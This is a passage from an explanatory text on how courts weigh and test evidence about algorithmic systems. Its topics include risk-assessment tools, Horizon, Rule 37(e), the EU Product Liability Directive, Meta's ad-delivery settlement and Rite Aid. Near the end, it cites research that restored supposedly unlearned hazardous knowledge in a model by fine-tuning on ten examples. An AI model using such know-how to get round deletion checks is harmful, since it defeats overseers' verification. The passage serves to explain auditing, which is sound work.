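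Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences in Canada for murder and attempted murder, objected to five tools that the country's prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. The tools' developers had tested them mostly on non-Indigenous people. The prison service had known about this concern since 2000 but had done no research on it, while the scores affected decisions about Ewert's security level and escorted leave.

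Ewert's expert thought that cultural differences probably distorted the scores to some degree, but could not say whether the effect was tolerable. The Federal Court of Appeal ruled against Ewert because this did not show that the tools were likely to give false results. The Supreme Court of Canada reversed that ruling by seven to two in *Ewert v. Canada (Correctional Service)* (2018). A statute requires the Correctional Service to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that its information about prisoners is accurate, and the service had kept using the tools without checking them. The two dissenters thought that the statute covered only the accuracy of records, such as a prisoner's age or convictions.

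Ewert still lost his constitutional claims. The Supreme Court of Canada found no proof that the tools overestimated the risk posed by Indigenous prisoners, and the missing research was the most likely source of such proof.

Loomis and Ewert faced similar gaps in the evidence. Nobody had completed a study of COMPAS on Wisconsin's population. In Ewert's case, a 2013 study suggested that one of the five tools predicted reoffending by Indigenous prisoners, but his expert discounted it, partly because the sample was small. The two cases ended differently partly because Canada's statute required the prison service to check, whereas Loomis relied on a general right to accurate information at sentencing. Later Canadian decisions have cited Ewert's case, including *R v. Natomagan*, which repeats a remark from the Federal Court's *Ewert v. Canada (Attorney General) et al* (2015) that a risk score sticks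 with an offender "like a branding".

### When to believe a vendor's own tests

Vendors usually know their systems better than anyone else, including which inputs cause trouble and how customers should set the systems up. Outside testers can get these details wrong. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union ran photographs of members of Congress through Amazon's Rekognition software, which wrongly matched 28 of them with police mugshots. Amazon objected that the test had used a confidence threshold of 80%, far below what it recommended for police work. The objection was fair, but 80% was the software's default setting, so a police force that failed to change it could have got the same results.

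Developers' own tests can also be the best evidence against an exaggerated claim. The Norwegian students reported where their model did badly, and the FTC based its case on their figures. In Loomis's case, a study for Northpointe and one by New York had both found COMPAS's predictions satisfactory, which makes Northpointe's study easier to believe.

Peer review helps too, but reviewers mostly examine the reasoning in a paper. They seldom rerun the software or see results that the developer discarded. So peer-reviewed studies that a developer co-wrote, like most of those on TrueAllele, still need independent confirmation.

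A vendor can mislead by publishing only its best test results, even when every published number is true. Suppose a tool is right 90% of the time, and the vendor tests it ten times on different sets of 100 cases. The best result will typically be about 94% or 95%. With 10,000 cases in each set, the best would be only about 90.5%, so selective publication exaggerates accuracy less when the tests are large.

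A vendor can make its evidence much more credible by recording, before the test, the hash of the version being tested, the measure, the number of cases and the result that would count as failure. Someone else, ideally a customer or a court's expert, would choose the cases from real use and withhold the correct answers until the vendor had handed over its outputs. The report would cover every run. If the claim reached court, the vendor would supply the result for each case and a witness who could answer questions about it. Workday's tests, which it kept privileged, have none of these safeguards.

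The other side can then check a sample of the vendor's results. If the vendor misreported 2% of them, an examiner who reran 200 randomly chosen cases on the frozen version would have a 98% chance of finding at least one misreported result. For software that gives the same answer every time, the rerun might take an afternoon. A vendor that refuses such a quick check gives the judge a good reason to put little weight on its figure.

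## Deciding when proof is missing

Sometimes a judge must decide a case without evidence to check, because a company has lost the log, is withholding the model or never recorded the result. Normally the party that has to prove a fact loses if the evidence is missing, and in disputes over AI systems that party is usually the person the system assessed. Courts and legislatures have developed four other responses.

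| Response | When it is available | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the gap against the claimant | By default | It rewards companies that keep poor records |
| Draw an adverse inference | A party lost or withheld evidence it should have kept or produced | The missing evidence might have been harmless |
| Shift the burden of proof | The claimant has shown a suspicious pattern, or the defendant broke a duty to keep records | An honest defendant may be unable to prove that it did nothing wrong |
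| Presume a defect | A statute's conditions are met, such as a refusal to disclose | Makers may pay for harm their products did not cause |
| Bar use of the system | A public body relies on results that the people affected cannot check | The public may lose a tool that works |

### Leaving the gap with the claimant

Fatemah Mehrara, an Iranian trained in chemical engineering, applied to study management in Canada. A visa officer refused her application, doubting that she would go home afterwards. The officer had used Chinook, the spreadsheet tool whose output the government deleted every day. Mehrara argued that the court could not review the decision properly without the deleted output. She also asked the court to stop presuming that officers who used Chinook had considered all the evidence.

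Justice Battista rejected both arguments in the Federal Court of Canada's *Judgment and Reasons* (2024). He found that, apart from the officer's working notes, the spreadsheets only rearranged information that was still in the main case file. Chinook can also display "risk indicators", which are warnings based on patterns in past applications, but the file showed that Mehrara's application had none. She still won because the officer's written reasons did not address her detailed study plan. The court sent the case to a different officer.

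The missing spreadsheets therefore did Mehrara little harm, but they would matter more to an applicant whose refusal was better reasoned. Chinook offers officers ready-made reasons to adapt, and a well-written template could hide the fact that nobody read the application. The court considered the spreadsheets irrelevant because nothing connected Chinook to the officer's mistake, yet they might have been the best evidence of such a connection. *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026) finds that applicants in earlier cases also lost this argument unless they could tie the tool to a specific error.

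Battista warned that daily deletion "may not reflect best practice" and that the record might be incomplete in another case, especially one with risk indicators. Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* concludes that people who want to know how the government uses such technology should file access-to-information requests and campaign for new legislation. An access request can't recover a spreadsheet that the government deleted the day it was created, though it can produce manuals and policies.

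### The English presumption that computers work

English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. A 1984 statute required anyone offering a computer record in a criminal trial to show that the computer had been operating properly. Parliament repealed that requirement in 1999 on the advice of the Law Commission, which had accepted that most computer errors are either easy to spot or come from mistakes in entering data. The older presumption then applied again, so a defendant has to point to some evidence of a fault before the prosecution must prove that the computer worked.

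The Post Office relied on this presumption when it prosecuted sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who run many of its branches, over shortfalls shown by its Horizon accounting system. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases based on Horizon data, and the Post Office itself brought about 700 of the prosecutions. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, went on trial in 2010 over a shortfall of about £74,000. Her lawyers repeatedly asked for records of Horizon's faults but did not get everything they asked for. The jury convicted her, and she was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison.

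In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had created false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, including Misra's, because the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose Horizon's problems. Parliament overturned most of the rest by statute in 2024. The presumption contributed to these convictions by letting prosecutors start from the position that Horizon was right, when only the Post Office and Fujitsu, which supplied the system, had the records that could show otherwise. The failure to disclose also contributed, since proper disclosure would have given defendants the evidence to rebut the presumption.

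Even an accurate system can be a poor basis for convictions. Suppose 10,000 branches each submit monthly accounts, and the software creates a false shortfall in one account in 10,000. That is 12 false shortfalls a year. If theft causes 24 real ones, a third of all shortfalls are false, even though the software is right 99.99% of the time. Prosecutors see only the accounts with shortfalls, so the system's general reliability is much weaker evidence about those accounts than a jury might think.

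In 2020 the barrister Paul Marshall and colleagues proposed that anyone relying on a computer record should first disclose the system's known errors, change logs and audits. If these revealed faults that might matter, that party would have to prove that the faults had not affected the record. A well-run organisation should already have these documents, so the proposal would be much less of a burden than requiring proof that every computer worked. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on reforming the presumption in criminal cases that computers work correctly.

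### Lost records and Rule 37(e)

The adverse inference dates back at least to *Armory v. Delamirie* (1722), in which a chimney sweep's boy took a jewel he had found to a goldsmith, who kept the stones. The judge told the jury to assume the stones were of the finest quality unless the goldsmith produced them.

How much a missing record proves depends on why it is missing. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a company's logs were damaging. Companies with damaging logs delete them half the time, and companies with harmless logs delete them 10% of the time. If the logs are gone, the chance that they were damaging rises to

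(0.4 × 0.5) ÷ (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 77%.

But if every company's software deletes all logs after 30 days, the deletion reveals nothing about their contents and the figure stays at 40%.

This reasoning supports the strict test that US federal courts have applied to lost electronic evidence since 2015. Before then, some courts allowed an adverse inference against a party that had only been careless. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure now requires a judge to ask several questions in order:

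1. Should the party have preserved the information because it was in a lawsuit or could expect one?
2. Did it lose the information because it failed to take reasonable steps?
3. Is it impossible to restore or replace the information through further discovery?
4. Did the loss harm the other side's case? If so, the judge may order measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm.
5. Did the party intend to deprive the other side of the information? Only then may the judge presume that it was unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must presume so, dismiss the case or enter judgment against the party. These sanctions do not require a separate finding of harm.

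Suppose an employer's hiring tool deletes its logs after 90 days. A rejected applicant's lawyer sends a letter on day 60 threatening to sue, and nobody turns off the deletion. If the employer still has the application and the same version of the tool, and the tool always gives the same answer to the same application, a rerun can replace the log and the rule provides no remedy. If the tool has changed, the judge could make the employer pay for other evidence and let the applicant tell the jury about the loss. The judge could tell the jury to presume that the tool had marked her down only if the employer meant to deprive her of the log, which an email saying "let it run out" might prove. If the letter had arrived on day 100 and the employer had no earlier reason to expect a claim, it would not have broken any duty under the rule.

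Many AI disputes do not meet the requirement that the loss be permanent. When OpenAI's engineers erased the publishers' search results, for example, the training data survived and could be searched again. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a fatal crash case tried in 2025, the claimants' expert recovered data that Tesla had said it could not find.

The main objection to the intent test is that a company can choose a short deletion period before anyone threatens to sue, and then lose damaging logs without intending to deprive a particular opponent of them. The test has a reasonable purpose, since companies that feared severe sanctions for every careless loss would keep enormous amounts of private data. In *Hoffer v. Tellone* (2025), the Second Circuit confirmed that negligence is not enough, but held that a party only has to show that intent is more likely than not.

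Claimants have a better remedy if they get a preservation or production order first. When a party disobeys a discovery order, Rule 37(b) allows the judge to treat the disputed facts as established, and its text does not require intent to deprive. An inference should still cover only what the missing item could have shown. For example, a lost log might justify presuming that a tool rejected one applicant, but not that the tool rejects older people in general, because the log could not have shown that.

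### Shifting the burden of proof

Rule 37(e) does not cover records that nobody created. In *Anderson v. Mt. Clemens Pottery* (1946), workers sued for unpaid wages, but their employer had not kept proper records of their hours. The US Supreme Court let them prove the hours by reasonable inference from the evidence they had. The employer then had to provide precise figures or show that the inference was unreasonable.

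That approach depends on a duty to keep records, which the employer had under federal wage law. It would suit cases where the law requires an AI system to keep logs, because a deployer that recorded nothing could not complain that the claimant's estimate was imprecise. It is harder to justify against a company that had no such duty.

European discrimination law reaches a similar result without a record-keeping duty. In the *Danfoss* case (1989), men at a Danish company earned 6.85% more than women on average, and employees could not work out how the company had calculated their pay supplements. The European Court of Justice held that if a pay system totally lacks transparency, and women earn less on average than men across a relatively large number of employees, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate. An employer that uses a secret scoring tool would be in much the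 same position.

A rejected job applicant may not have the averages. In *Meister* (2012), a German software company twice turned down an engineer, Galina Meister, without an interview and would not say whom it had hired. The same court held that she had no right to see the successful candidate's file, but that a judge could treat the company's refusal to give any information as one of the facts that might shift the burden of proof. This would help claimants like the people suing Workday, who don't have the applicants' ages. But the refusal is only one factor, and a company may have good privacy reasons for it.

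The objection is strongest when the defendant doesn't have the evidence either. A small employer that rents a hiring tool may be unable to get the weights, the training data or even the vendor's test results. Shifting the burden of proof to that employer could make it liable for a system it cannot examine. The employer could protect itself by demanding access in the contract, but a business with ten employees has little power to negotiate with a large vendor.

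### Presuming a defect in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes companies liable for harm caused by defective products, and it counts software as a product. The claimant must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. But once she presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, a court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. Courts must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate. They can also protect trade secrets and require the company to present the evidence in an easily understandable form.

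Suppose that in February 2027 a company launches an app that recommends insulin doses. The app recommends 12 units to a user whose usual dose is four. Her blood sugar drops sharply, and she falls and breaks her hip. She has her hospital records and a screenshot of the recommendation. These should make her claim plausible, so the court orders the company to disclose the version of the app she used, its test results and its logs.

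If the company refuses, the court presumes that the app was defective. It makes a separate presumption that the defect caused her injury if the damage is "of a kind typically consistent with the defect", and a collapse in blood sugar is typical of too much insulin.

She could also establish a defect by showing that the app broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm, or that an obvious malfunction caused the damage. An obvious malfunction would be easy to show if the app had recommended 400 units, but is less clear at 12.

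Even if the company discloses everything it has, her expert might still be unable to explain the recommendation. The court must then presume a defect, causation or both if they are excessively difficult for her to prove, particularly because of technical complexity, and she shows that what she wants presumed is likely. Suppose tests show that in every 1,000 uses, the app itself produces 30 threefold overdoses and users' typing errors cause another 10. The app would then account for three quarters of such overdoses, which is good evidence that it caused hers.

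The company can rebut any of these presumptions. A log showing that she had entered 120 grams of carbohydrate instead of 40 would probably be enough. The Directive therefore gives makers a good reason to keep logs, since a company without them may have no way to answer the claim.

However, the duty to disclose covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal". A company that never created a log has not obviously failed to disclose it, so the easiest presumption may not apply. The user would then have to rely on the provision for excessive difficulties, or show that not keeping the log broke a relevant safety requirement.

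The law firm CMS points out that a manufacturer may have to prepare an accessible summary for the person suing it, which independent experts have usually done until now. This duty is unusual, but without it the person suing might receive 100,000 files that only the manufacturer's engineers can interpret. A more serious objection is that, when the true explanation for an injury is too complex for either side to prove, a company could pay for an injury its product did not cause. In the insulin example, the app would not be the cause of a quarter of such overdoses.

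The condition that a defect must be "likely" also limits how much the presumption can help. In a country where civil claimants only have to show that a fact is more likely than not, a claimant who meets the condition may already have proved her case. The presumption is more useful in countries such as Germany, where judges normally have to be fully convinced.

The Directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files, but not a lost job offer or a refused tenancy. It would therefore not help a European applicant in Derek Mobley's position.

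Member states must write the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. With less than four months left, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve others had draft legislation, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands the furthest along. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Finland and Sweden had proposed wording that might make the presumption for excessive difficulties easier to obtain, although the Directive generally forbids national rules that are stricter or more lenient than its own.

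A country's delay in implementing a directive matters to claimants because they generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. Their courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible, and claimants can sometimes seek compensation from the state.

The new rules apply to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a later substantial modification or update may bring an older product under them. If a maker retrains its AI system every few months, the parties could argue at length about which update counts.

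### Barring use of the system

A court can also stop a public body from using a system that the people it affects cannot check. Houston's school district rated teachers with EVAAS, a program from the software company SAS that estimates each teacher's effect on test results. SAS kept the program secret even from the district, which did not audit the scores. The teachers' expert saw far more of the code than any teacher could but still could not reproduce the scores.

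Teachers' EVAAS scores are hard to check partly because each score depends on everyone else's. EVAAS compares the progress of a teacher's students with the state average for the same grade or course. Suppose there are only three teachers, whose students gain 10, 12 and 14 points. The average is 12, so the teachers score −2, 0 and +2. If the third class really gained 8 points and someone entered 14 by mistake, the correct average is 10 and the scores should be 0, +2 and −2. The first teacher looked ineffective because of an error in a colleague's data, and she could not have found the error in her own records.

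One error barely changes a statewide average. But EVAAS calculated scores to two decimal places and sorted teachers by fixed cut-offs, so a teacher at −2.01 got a worse rating than one at −1.99. The district told teachers that it would not promptly correct a mistake, because it would have to pay for a new analysis of the entire district, which might change everyone else's results.

Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith's *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, 2017) compared the Houston teachers to two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over drug tests. The laboratory had destroyed the controllers' urine samples, and an appeals court ruled in 1982 that due process entitled them to run their own tests. The teachers had no way to test their scores either. Smith wrote that the proper remedy was "to overturn the policy, while leaving the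 trade secrets intact", and he did not order SAS to reveal its program.

Judge Smith did not find that the scores were wrong. He rejected the teachers' claim that using them was irrational, and one of the teachers' own experts had agreed that the scores were correlated with teachers' effect on test results. He also did not issue a final ban, because he was only deciding whether the due process claim could go forward. The case settled that October. According to a union press release reproduced in *Good News VAM Is Dead in Houston* (Ravitch, 2017), the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over these scores as long as the teachers could not independently test or challenge them. This is a sensible form of ban because a vendor can either keep its secrets or regain the business by opening its system to testing.

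But its reach is limited. The US Constitution's guarantee of due process binds governments, and the teachers could use it only because their contracts gave them a protected interest in their jobs. A private school could generally dismiss a teacher over the same score without violating that guarantee.

A Dutch court used the right to private life in a similar way. The government's SyRI system combined tax, housing, benefits and other records to identify people who might be committing fraud. It gave points for each warning sign, more for rarer ones, and flagged anyone whose total passed a cut-off. The state would not reveal the signs because it feared people would change their behaviour to avoid them.

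In *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), The Hague District Court accepted that fighting benefit fraud was important enough to justify some intrusion. But the judges could not verify the state's description of SyRI as a simple decision tree, or see how officials had validated it. The government had used SyRI only in what it considered problem neighbourhoods, and without seeing the risk model, the judges could not tell whether the safeguards against bias were adequate. They ruled that the legislation behind SyRI had no binding effect for the organisations that sued and the people they represented.

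The court did not find that SyRI had discriminated against anyone. It also refused to order the state to disclose the risk model, partly because claimants could seek it through a separate administrative procedure. The ruling protected people from future use of the system, but those SyRI had already flagged still could not learn from the ruling whether the flag was correct.

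## Orders that can be checked after judgment

The judges in The Hague could block SyRI without measuring how well it worked. A court that lets a company keep using a system on condition that the system improves has a harder job, because someone must later be able to check whether it has improved.

### Wording the finding and the order

"The tool discriminates against older applicants" is a poor finding because if the vendor updates the tool, nobody will know whether the finding still applies. In the earlier hiring example, a court could instead write: "From January to June 2025, version 4.2 of the tool, on this employer's settings, advanced 20% of 1,000 applicants over 40 and 30% of 1,000 younger ones. The gap was 10 percentage points, with a 95% range of 6 to 14."

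This wording includes the version, period, population, measure and uncertainty, so another expert can repeat the count on version 5. If the judge also finds that the tool caused the gap, that finding should go in a separate sentence, because it depends on different evidence and an appeal court might accept the gap but reject the cause.

Under US federal procedure, an injunction must describe in reasonable detail what it forbids or requires. An order to "stop discriminating" hardly does that for software that a company retrains every month. A better order specifies a measurement, a threshold, a tester and a date for each test.

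The threshold has to allow for sampling error. Suppose no more than 10% of a benefits program's fraud flags may be wrong, and a tester reviews 400 of them. If the judge applies the limit to the measured error rate, a program with a true rate of exactly 10% will fail about half the time by chance. If the judge requires the whole 95% confidence interval to fall below 10%, the program will need a measured rate of about 7% to pass. Either rule can work, as long as the judge specifies in the order which one applies.

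### Meta's housing advertisements

In 2022 Meta and the US government agreed to an unusually detailed order. The U.S. Department of Justice's case page for *United States v. Meta Platforms* summarises the allegation that Meta's algorithms relied partly on legally protected characteristics, such as race and sex, to choose which users saw housing advertisements. Even if a landlord aimed an advertisement at a whole city, the software might show it mostly to white people. Meta denied wrongdoing and paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum at the time. Because the parties settled, no court determined how the algorithms had behaved.

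The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) required Meta to stop offering housing advertisers a tool that found people similar to their existing customers. Any advertiser could check this by looking for the tool. Meta also had to build a Variance Reduction System to bring the audience that saw each housing advertisement closer to the audience that could have seen it, a requirement that was much harder to check.

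The system works by changing bids. When Meta has space for an advertisement, its software runs an auction among those aimed at that user. As Imana, Shen and colleagues explain in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025), each advertisement's score is

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score.

The estimated action rate is a prediction of how likely the user is to respond, for example by clicking. If the software predicts that women will click more often than men, it will tend to show the advertisement to more women. The new system periodically measures who has seen the advertisement, then raises or lowers the bid for further users to correct the imbalance. Meta gets users' sex from their profiles and estimates their race with the surname-and-neighbourhood method described earlier.

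The settlement measures the imbalance as

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − actual share|.

A group's actual share is its share of the advertisement's impressions, meaning the times Meta displayed the advertisement. Its eligible share is its share of all advertising impressions in the past 30 days among users who fit the advertiser's criteria. Suppose the eligible shares are 30% Black, 20% Hispanic, 45% white and 5% other, and the actual shares are 22%, 18%, 54% and 6%. The differences add up to 20 points, and the variance is half of that, or 10%.

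In a joint letter to the court, the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) set out the percentages of advertisements that had to stay within variances of 10% and 5%. The targets rose twice during 2023, then stayed the same. The table covers advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions. Targets were slightly lower for those with at least 300. The results come from Guidehouse's first report and its *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

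| Measure | Target for April 2023 | Result | Target from December 2023 | Result, May to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance of 10% or less | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% or less | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% or less | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% or less | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta passed every test in the table, but the letter gives no figures from before the system existed, so the results alone do not show how much difference the system made.

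### What the reviewer could check

Guidehouse, a consulting firm, reviewed Meta's figures every four months. Meta proposed the firm and paid it, and the Justice Department consented. If Meta missed its targets in two consecutive periods, the parties could begin a dispute process that might end in court.

Guidehouse recalculated the results from totals that Meta supplied for each advertisement, and its figures matched Meta's exactly. It had no records of individual users, so it tested Meta's method on invented records. Those tests showed that the results could depend on the random noise Meta added to protect privacy, and on how high the estimated probability had to be before the software assigned someone to a racial group. Guidehouse considered Meta's choices reasonable. It also recalculated the 2024 results as if every advertisement with a very small sample or inconsistent counts had failed,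 and Meta still met all its targets. These checks are strong evidence that Meta did the arithmetic correctly, but weaker evidence that the totals were right.

The agreement gave Guidehouse a right to the information it needed to check the targets, but no clear right to anything else, such as what advertisers paid or how many different people saw each advertisement.

### What the targets missed

The variance formula is lenient when a group is small. If Black users account for 10% of eligible impressions and an advertisement reaches none of them, its variance is ½ × (10% + 10%), or 10%, which meets the looser threshold. The advertisement would fail the stricter threshold, but up to 39% of the larger advertisements could exceed it.

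Imana and colleagues point out that the formula counts impressions, not people. If the eligible shares are equal, an advertisement that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times has a variance of zero. The targets also give every advertisement the same weight, but in a sample of about 33,000 political advertisements, the largest 19% had 79% of the impressions. If housing advertisements are similar, Meta could have ignored the largest 19% and still met its 81% target for race. The researchers do not show that Meta did this, but it would not be visible in the table's percentages.

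They also tested the system by buying 36 pairs of identical advertisements and labelling one in each pair as housing, so that Meta would apply the system to it. The advertisements were for other things, such as golf and university courses, because Meta requires advertisers to label real housing advertisements. In all 18 pairs that tested race, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it.

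This comparison makes the system look somewhat better than it is. The researchers could not see Meta's eligible shares, so they estimated them from the average audience of the labelled advertisements. Those advertisements were therefore likely to look close to the baseline.

The cost results do not depend on that estimate. For the same budget, labelled advertisements reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12%. In four of six comparisons using a hair product advertisement, fewer people in both groups saw it. Meta could therefore meet its targets while fewer people, including those the settlement was supposed to help, saw housing advertisements. Requiring Meta to reach a minimum number of people in each group would have addressed this.

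Still, the binding targets seem to have made a difference. Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) described extending the system beyond housing, and the company later applied it voluntarily to job and credit advertisements. When the researchers labelled the hair-product advertisement as housing, about 43% to 44% of its audience was Black. With a job or credit label, the share was 55% to 60%, not far below the 60% to 65% with no label. The evidence is limited to one advertisement shown to three audiences, but it suggests that the same system did much less where no court had set a target.

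The settlement's requirements applied only during its term, which was due to end on 27 June 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice last updated its case page in January 2025, and the latest results listed there are for August 2024. An order could prevent such a gap by requiring the tester to publish each report by a fixed date. Outsiders can still test the system. At $20 per advertisement, the 36 pairs of advertisements cost at most $1,440 in advertising.

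### Idaho's budget tool

A court can also order testing without setting a number. Idaho used a formula to set care budgets for about 4,000 adults with developmental disabilities, and some had their budgets cut by more than half. The state refused to explain the cuts, calling the formula a trade secret. The recipients sued in 2012, in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, and obtained the formula's weights and the data behind it. Richard Eppink, one of their lawyers, later said that before building the formula, the state had discarded two thirds of its records because of errors.

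Idaho did not regularly test the tool's accuracy. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2016) largely favoured the Medicaid recipients. It required the state to test its automated systems for reliability and accuracy, according to the ACLU's *Federal Court Rules Against Idaho Department of Health and Welfare in Medicaid Class Action*.

The parties then settled, and the state agreed to build a new tool. In October 2016, Courthouse News quoted the judge's estimate that this might take two years. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2025) records that the court approved the settlement in January 2017 and kept the power to enforce it. The ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025) reports that the state missed its own 2020 target date and a final court deadline in 2022.

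Part of the trouble came from the tool Idaho wanted to use as a replacement. After losing a case about a secret formula, the state spent years on the Supports Intensity Scale, an assessment that recipients could not check because its publisher does not let them see the manual. In 2023 Magistrate Judge Candy Dale ruled that the state could not withhold the manual throughout the process, including appeals, according to the ACLU of Idaho. Idaho Business Review's *Federal judge makes ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit* (2023) lists the alternatives she offered, such as giving recipients independent assessors who have the manual, or choosing a different tool.

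In 2024 the court appointed a special master to help create the new system (ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*). The state was still holding public updates on the assessment tool in September 2025, more than nine years after the ruling. Until the new model is ready, each recipient's budget stays at its highest level since July 2011, according to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*.

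The freeze protects people from a bad tool but does not show whether the next one is any good. A judge could set a date for a trial run in which the new tool calculates budgets for 400 recipients without changing what they receive. Independent assessors would work out what care each person needs, and the tool would fail if more than, say, 2% of its budgets were too small to cover that care. The state could still dispute the 2% limit, but not whether the tool had met it.

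### Rite Aid and the problem of deletion

The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to look for suspected shoplifters. In December 2023 the FTC alleged that the software had produced thousands of false matches, that these were more likely in stores in Black and Asian neighbourhoods, and that Rite Aid had not tested the software's accuracy before using it. Staff had searched an 11-year-old girl after one false match.

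Rite Aid settled, and the order barred it from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. The order also required Rite Aid to test any other automated biometric surveillance system before use and at least once a year afterwards, and to stop using the system if the company could not control the risks. It did not set a maximum error rate. Rite Aid closed its last stores in October 2025, so those tests will probably never happen.

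The company also had to delete the photographs and any models or algorithms it had developed from them, and tell others who had received them to do the same. Proving deletion is difficult because a search can miss copies. An examiner who searches the company's storage for a file's hash will miss any altered copy, and a contractor may have kept a backup. The best evidence is usually a list of everywhere the file went, a deletion record for each copy, and a sworn statement from someone who could be punished if it is false.

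Deleting faces from a watchlist is easier than removing what a model learned from them. The watchlist's photographs, and the numerical descriptions the software makes from them, are normally stored in a database. An examiner can submit a deleted person's photograph and check that nothing matches. But if the developer also trained the model on those photographs, deleting the files leaves the model's weights unchanged.

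The surest remedy is to train a new model without the data. The developer can record the hash of the remaining dataset, the code and the random seeds, so that an examiner can check the work by rerunning part of the training. Retraining a large model may cost millions of dollars. In 2021, Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a cheaper method, in which the developer splits the training data into parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. If one person's data is all in one of 20 equal parts, removing it takes about a twentieth of the original work. But the developer has to split the data before training, and the combined model may be less accurate.

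Other methods adjust the existing weights so that the model appears to forget. In 2024, Jakub Łucki and colleagues took a model that had supposedly unlearned hazardous knowledge and restored most of it by training the model on ten unrelated examples. An output test can therefore reveal that deletion failed, but passing the test doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone.

An examiner also cannot settle the matter by inspecting the weights. Anvith Thudi and colleagues showed in 2022 that training with and without a particular item can produce almost identical weights. The examiner therefore has to use the training records to check how the developer produced the model.

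### What evidence each remedy leaves

| Remedy | How to check it | Evidence it produces | Evidence it may lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop using the tool | Look at settings, vendor invoices and the reasons given for decisions | Very little | Any chance to measure the tool's errors in use |
| Meet a numerical target | Recalculate the figures and run independent tests | A series of comparable results | Little, if the company keeps each version |
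| Build a new tool | Test it on real cases before it affects anyone | Design documents and test results | The old version, unless someone preserves it |
| Delete data and models | Trace every copy and review the training records | A list of where the data went | The data and models themselves |

A ban is easy to enforce. Houston's teachers, for example, could hold their district to its promise by checking the reasons it gave for dismissals. But the settlement did not require anyone to find out how often the scores had been wrong. That information would have helped teachers in other districts that used the same program.

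Deletion can do more damage to later cases. A customer whom Rite Aid's staff wrongly searched might need the photograph, the alert and the software version to prove her claim. Before ordering deletion, a court can have a neutral custodian keep a sealed copy of the match records and the model until the time limit for claims has passed. The photographs are more difficult, because keeping them continues the intrusion the order is supposed to end. The company could first tell everyone it can identify that deletion is coming, and the custodian could then keep only the photographs of people who ask for theirs to be kept.
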